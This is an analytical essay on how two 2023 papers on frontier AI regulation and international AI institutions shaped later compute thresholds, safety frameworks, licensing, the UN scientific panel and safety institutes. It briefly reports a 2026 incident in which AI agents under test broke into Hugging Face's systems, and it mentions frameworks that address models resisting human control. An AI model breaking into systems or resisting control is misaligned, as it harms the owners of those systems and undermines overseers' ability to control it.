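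This is the same general idea as the paper's table of four risk levels, in which the response depends on the risk found. The guide also recommended outside testing, customer identity checks and the ability to withdraw a model quickly, all of which Anderljung and colleagues had proposed. But the government noted that several companies were already putting capability scaling into practice, so it probably took the idea largely from them. The guide left out the paper's plan for common standards that could later become law. It let each company choose its own thresholds and stated that nothing in it was mandatory.

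The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants wanted the voluntary commitments to become law in due course. Some suggested that governments should in certain cases presume a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe. This would create "gates" that a model had to pass before release, which would amount to deployment licensing. The participants agreed only to return to the subject at later summits.

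The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced firmer promises but no mandatory checks before a model's release. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025 defining which risks it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. One signatory was the Chinese company Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. In 2026, Epoch AI used an open-weight GLM model to turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks. Releasing that model did not necessarily break Zhipu's promise, because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

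Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The framework is built on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds protection. The first version set levels for biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomy and AI research itself. DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, so that it would have warning before a model reached a level. A model that reaches a level is supposed to get stronger protection against theft and misuse. Revisions in 2025 added harmful manipulation and dealt more fully with models that might resist human control.

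DeepMind's own evaluation paper of May 2023 is a more likely source for the framework than either July paper, since the framework is largely a plan for carrying out the tests described in the May paper. But its three-month interval matches the one in the regulation paper. Allan Dafoe, one of the three DeepMind leaders who announced the framework, also co-wrote the institutions paper and gave feedback on the regulation paper.

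### Compute thresholds in law

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it from theft and the results of their safety tests. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same threshold in July. It is unclear whether the order took the number from them, because executive orders do not list their sources and 10²⁶ was a natural choice for anyone who wanted a round figure just above the computation used to train any existing model. When Anderljung and Korinek discussed the order two months later, they took credit for the term "frontier" but not for the number.

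Several other laws now use compute thresholds, and none of them cites the paper.

| Measure | Which models or developers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of October 2023 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
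| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which the law presumes to pose "systemic risk" | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025, with fines scheduled from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties only for developers with annual revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | Took effect in January 2026 |
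| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, much as in California after amendments | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 |

All four measures give officials more "visibility", in the paper's term, and none requires a licence. SB 53 is in some ways the closest to the paper, since it combines the 10²⁶ threshold with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning, which deals with the gap that Anderljung and colleagues had noticed just below the threshold. But each company writes the safety framework that it must publish and follow.

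The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the original GPT-4 would have exceeded it. The open-weight model Kimi K2.5, which outscored GPT-4 using far less compute, falls below both thresholds. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, so the European threshold exempts models less completely than the one Anderljung and colleagues had in mind.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, criticised the use of compute thresholds in the 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Better data and algorithms let small models beat much larger ones, and a model can also improve after training by using more compute on each answer, which doesn't count towards the threshold. Hooker found little justification for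 the particular numbers governments had picked and expected fixed thresholds to fail. If governments insisted on using compute, Hooker wanted thresholds that are updated as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

Anderljung and colleagues had already raised the problem of better algorithms in the 2023 paper and suggested that the threshold should fall over time. In 2024 Anderljung and Korinek called compute a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. They did not foresee that legislators would adopt the number and leave out the formula for adjusting it. Neither American state sets an automatic adjustment, though California's technology department has to review the definitions every year and recommend changes. A threshold can still be useful for deciding which developers to question, because it is easy to apply and exempts most of them, but the Kimi case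 suggests that it is a poor way to decide which models are safe enough to ignore.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, with the companies chosen by a measure such as annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company protects its secrets, runs its experiments and uses its models internally, and that rules attached to a single finished model can miss all of this. Anderljung and colleagues had already noted in a footnote to *Frontier AI Regulation* that a government could license either the activity or the organisation. California's revenue test partly adopts the company-based approach. It also shows the weakness of choosing companies by size, because a well-funded laboratory with few customers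 escapes the heaviest duties however capable its models are.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In January 2024 Anderljung and Korinek wrote that an apartment building under construction received more public oversight than a frontier model. They said it was not clear that the government could do anything if the Commerce Department learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model. They reviewed existing powers that the government might use, including the president's emergency authority and the Energy Department's control over weapons-related information, and concluded that none was designed for the purpose. They proposed a new federal regulator. They also wanted companies to make a "safety case" for the riskiest systems, a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk.

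Congress created no such regulator, but in 2026 the government restricted model releases by other means. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an analysis published in Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

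These events come closer to the paper's most controversial proposal than anything else since 2023, yet nothing on the public record connects them with it. They also do not meet most of the conditions that Anderljung and colleagues set. One condition was evidence of possible large-scale harm, which is easier to find now that AI can turn a software patch into an attack. But the researchers wanted governments to develop standards and tests first, so that a developer would know what it had to show to get a licence. They also called for checks on officials, because control over who may release a model has "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests. In early November 2026 the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's models failed a test, or what changed in the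 nineteen days before they came back.

On 29 September 2026 several companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This agreement is closer to the paper's second safety standard, scrutiny by outside experts. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Anderljung and colleagues had proposed audits "against *established* safety and risk-management frameworks", but the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before those standards exist.

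## The four international bodies proposed, and what exists in their place

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" starts from problems that cross borders, including misuse and rivalry between states. Poorer countries may also lack the computing power, internet access and trained people to benefit from advanced AI, and companies may not want to export it to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules. Ho and colleagues derive four objectives from these problems and ask which of eight functions an international body might usefully perform for each objective.

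| Function | Spreading the benefits | Harmonising regulation | Safe development and use | Managing rivalry between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support safety research | No | No | Maybe | No |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Develop frontier AI | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Distribute AI and help people use it | Yes | No | Maybe | Maybe |
| Set safety standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
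| Help countries apply the standards | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monitor compliance | No | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Control inputs such as chips | No | No | Maybe | Yes |

A "yes" seems to mean that the function would serve the objective, not that governments could carry it out. Ho and colleagues answer "maybe" for safety and "yes" only for rivalry on both monitoring and the control of chips. That is reasonable, because a government can police its own companies, but rivals have little reason to trust each other's promises to hold back if neither can check on the other. But rivals are also the least likely to admit each other's inspectors. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult between opposing powers, though they think smaller rivalries may be manageable.

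Controlling inputs would also get harder as training costs fall. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years, and a regulator would have to monitor far smaller chip purchases to detect its training.

Ho and colleagues assign the eight functions to four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would build consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organization would perform all four rule-making functions, a Frontier AI Collaborative would develop and distribute models, and an AI Safety Project would do research. Existing organisations could fill these roles, and one institution could fill several. In 2023 the OECD and the G7 were already doing some consensus-building, and the United States, Japan and the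 Netherlands restricted chip exports to China, but no international body monitored compliance with AI safety rules.

### A shared account of the evidence

Ho and colleagues modelled the Commission on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body in which scientists assess climate research for governments. They hoped that a similar body for AI would narrow the disagreement among experts and help governments prepare for risks.

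"International Institutions for Advanced AI" mainly questioned whether its proposed Commission on Frontier AI would have enough science to assess. The latest IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin. The paper also raised political concerns. A panel with members from everywhere would have more legitimacy but might find it harder to agree, and there was no established discipline like climate science to protect it from governments' interests. The paper suggested that a smaller, less formal group of advisers might keep up better with the technology.

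Governments have since created one body of each kind. At the Bletchley summit they agreed to support what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the institutions paper. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Around thirty countries nominated advisers for the first edition, but the writers controlled the content. This is close to the informal panel that Ho and colleagues thought might work better.

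The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI looks more like the Commission. The General Assembly established it in August 2025, and its 40 members come from all regions. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and its main warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. The next annual report is due in time for a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the page introducing the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

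Bengio connects the institutions paper to both bodies, but that does not show that it led to either. The UN traces its panel to the Assembly's resolution. The idea of an IPCC for AI also predates the paper. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, who reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions in LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, note that France and Canada planned an intergovernmental panel on AI in 2018. That plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser body.

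The worry about politics has proved fair. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warned in June that scientific panels lose authority and decline unless they balance credibility with political legitimacy (Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). A month later, Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, complained that the 40 experts had agreed on a definition of AI that leaves out the people who design and train it. Salvaggio considers this apparent neutrality political because it makes it harder to hold anyone accountable.

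Speed has been less of a problem than Ho and colleagues feared. An IPCC assessment takes years, but on 21 September the UN panel published a brief on an incident from that summer, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel thought that stopping the agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones, but it did not predict a severe loss of control (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

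Evidence is still scarce. Maas and Villalobos cite two objections that apply to any such body: the IPCC followed almost two decades of international climate assessments, which AI has not had, and researchers who study digital technology often cannot get the data they need. The UN panel describes a related dilemma: policymakers need evidence to act well, but may be too late if they wait until it is clear.

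### Standards, and someone to check them

The Advanced AI Governance Organization is the most ambitious of the four. It would set international safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. Ho and colleagues compare it with three existing bodies: the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets aviation standards and audits how countries apply them; the Financial Action Task Force, which does much the same for rules against money laundering; and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material into weapons.

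These precedents differ in how intrusive they are. Under the least intrusive approach, countries would report on themselves, as they do on their emissions under the Paris Agreement. A stricter body would examine each country's laws and enforcement, as ICAO does. The strictest would find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues note that more intrusive monitoring is harder to agree on, and that negotiators never managed to add verification to the treaty banning biological weapons.

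Ho and colleagues also worry that international standards take a long time to negotiate, while models that were at the frontier a year ago are already outdated and widely available. It is also hard to decide which models the body should cover when billions of people use AI every day. The most serious difficulty is getting countries to join. Ho and colleagues suggest rewarding members with access to AI or computing power, or refusing to import AI from countries the body has not certified, much as countries close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification.

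In August 2023 Robert Trager, another co-author of the institutions paper, and colleagues turned the aviation idea into a detailed scheme. As LawAI summarises it, an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. Each country would set up its own regulator to supervise its developers, and the organisation would judge whether its oversight met the international standard. Members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed, and against those that used AI from uncertified countries in their supply chains. Domestic officials would carry out inspections, so companies would not have to show their secrets to foreigners. Governments that lacked the staff could ask the organisation to monitor developers for them.

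The scheme is a practical answer to the problem of secrecy, and a small country that depended on foreign markets would have a strong reason to comply. It would work less well against the countries that matter most, because few governments could afford to stop trading with the United States or China over a failed certification. Trade barriers also do little about open-weight models, which do not pass through customs.

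No international body had inspection or licensing powers over AI in late 2026. The newest candidate is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, founded in Shanghai in July. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims would suit a standards body, but they are too general to show that it could inspect a data centre or certify a country. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, linked the organization to an initiative that President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, not to the institutions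 paper.

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a different kind of body in the same month. The United States would lead it, and it would test frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms, with funding from those firms and supervision from a federal agency. Hassabis's body would likewise have industry funding and US government oversight, and it would include technical experts, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

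By August, Hassabis was stepping back from the daily running of DeepMind and using the time to promote the idea. The body would legally be an American regulator, although Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI’s top table* (2026) called it a "global watchdog". It has more in common with the licensing agency in "Frontier AI Regulation" than with an organisation of states, though other countries might come to rely on its tests. Ho and colleagues had allowed for something like this, since they thought a small group of leading or allied countries might have to deal with urgent risks first, but they warned that this could make it harder to bring in others later.

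### The trouble with an "IAEA for AI"

Much of the debate about such an organisation is over whether the IAEA is a sensible model. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that most of those discussing an IAEA for AI also stress its limits. Software is easier to copy and harder to find than uranium, which inspectors can count and weigh. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster than treaties do, the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, and no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real.

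Supporters answer the point about software by focusing on hardware. Mauricio Baker, whose study of nuclear verification Hatz discusses, argues that checking compliance could become about as manageable for AI as it has been for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues agree that chips are the best place to apply controls, because few companies make them. But they point out that chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and that releasing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. The second point is more damaging, because an inspector who counts every chip in a country still cannot prevent someone there from running a model that a foreign company trained and released.

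*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more gradual route. National safety institutes will probably want to coordinate how they test models, and an international agency could help them. The agency would write common standards, monitor compliance and help more countries benefit from AI. Governments might let its auditors into their data centres, but only later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes a stricter approach and treats the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies as the strongest precedents, because they combine legal obligations with technical inspections.

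Hatz defends the comparison on different grounds, arguing that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ, because it gives people concepts to think with, makes bold proposals respectable and shows what to avoid. Hatz's example of a mistake to avoid is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. According to one of the studies in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. This defence supports using the analogy to think about AI governance, but it does not make an AI inspectorate any more feasible. The Baruch Plan is also an awkward precedent for both of 2026's proposals, since China has little reason to trust a watchdog under American oversight, nor the United States an organisation based in Shanghai.

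Maas and Villalobos object more broadly that plans modelled on decades-old institutions often don't fully account for how much diplomacy has changed. States now tend to extend existing rules and organisations instead of creating new ones, and the United States increasingly prefers non-binding agreements to treaties. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted many overlapping institutions with no single body in charge, which describes late 2026 well. The United States and China, whose consent matters most, have only started talking. In September, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #82* that AI had been a major subject during Xi's visit to the White House, and described the talks as the beginning of a dialogue.

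### Sharing AI with countries that cannot build it

The Frontier AI Collaborative would get advanced AI to people whom the market serves badly. Its main precedent is Gavi, a partnership of governments, companies and charities that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. Ho and colleagues argue that companies might neglect such countries because their models may not handle the local languages or values, their prices may be too high, and they may protect their secrets by restricting access so tightly that nobody can adapt the models to local needs. The Collaborative could buy access from leading developers, pay for better-suited models or build its own.

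Governments could also offer the Frontier AI Collaborative's technology as a reward for joining a safety regime. If the Collaborative were a neutral group of countries with strong AI of its own, countries might be less afraid of falling behind in a race. Experts could use its models to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers found them. Ho and colleagues call these ideas speculative.

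The comparison with vaccines fails on proliferation because a general-purpose model, unlike a vaccine, might become a weapon when more people have it. The models most useful for defence are also likely to be among the most dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues suggest securing the weights tightly and excluding states that are likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. A Collaborative that sold access through its own servers could keep some control, but it would not provide the deeper access that was part of the reason for creating it.

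Ho and colleagues also noted that many communities lack the infrastructure, education and local businesses to make use of AI even if someone gives it to them. Fixing this would be expensive, and they were unsure that the money would do more good there than in other development programmes.

Open-weight models now provide part of the access that the Collaborative was meant to provide, without any international agreement. The best of them are only months behind closed models. This weakens the case for an organisation that distributes models, and weakens the political bargain even more, because access is a poor reward for good behaviour if countries can get nearly equivalent models for free. But running a large model still takes expensive hardware and skilled people, so the obstacles that Ho and colleagues thought were more fundamental than access remain.

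Existing schemes deal with some of those obstacles on a small scale. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, or 1,000 a year spread over dozens of countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members asked the secretary-general for ways to fund AI capacity-building, including a possible global fund. Governments, foundations and companies launched the Current AI partnership at the Paris summit in February 2025, with an initial $400 million to fund public-interest AI such as open datasets and tools. None of these schemes uses pooled money to bargain with the leading developers, which was the feature of Gavi that mattered most to Ho and colleagues.

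### A CERN for safety research

Ho and colleagues modelled the AI Safety Project on CERN, the European physics laboratory where many countries share a particle accelerator that none would build alone, and on ITER, an international nuclear fusion experiment. The Project would bring together leading researchers and engineers, give them substantial computing power and arrange access to companies' models. They would study how to make advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse, and share their safety findings with the world.

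Ho and colleagues propose a whole institution for safety research, which is odd because safety research has only a single "maybe" in their table. The hesitation comes from two practical problems. First, safety researchers may do their best work inside the companies that build the models, so moving them could make those companies less safe. Ho and colleagues suggest letting people hold posts in both places. Second, companies may refuse to share their models for fear that someone will copy them. Some research needs only limited access, however. Researchers can often test a model's behaviour through the same interface that customers use, and those who study its internal workings need the weights but can often use an older model.

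The idea of a CERN for AI has remained popular, though often for purposes other than safety. In February 2025 the European Commission compared its plan for very large AI data centres to CERN. European scientists and companies would share the centres to build advanced models, whereas Ho and colleagues proposed a laboratory for making such models safe.

The closest thing to the Safety Project is a network of government institutes that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, compared tools for testing AI agents and completed their first joint guide to good practice, according to the AI Security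 Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutions paper is probably not the source of the network, because Britain was already planning the forerunner of its institute, the Foundation Model Taskforce, when Ho and colleagues wrote. They mentioned the Taskforce as something that might grow into a multilateral research effort.

The network coordinates national institutes but is not itself a laboratory. Its members do not jointly own a large stock of computing power for common experiments, which would be the equivalent of CERN's accelerator. China is not a member, so the network lacks researchers from one of the two leading AI powers.

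Its strongest members also lack secure access to the models. Britain's institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that the access it depends on has been under threat. Its American counterpart had no leader in November 2026, according to Euronews' *US centre for AI safety left leaderless* (2026). A full-scale Safety Project would have had the same weakness, because Ho and colleagues expected it to get its models through voluntary agreements with the companies.
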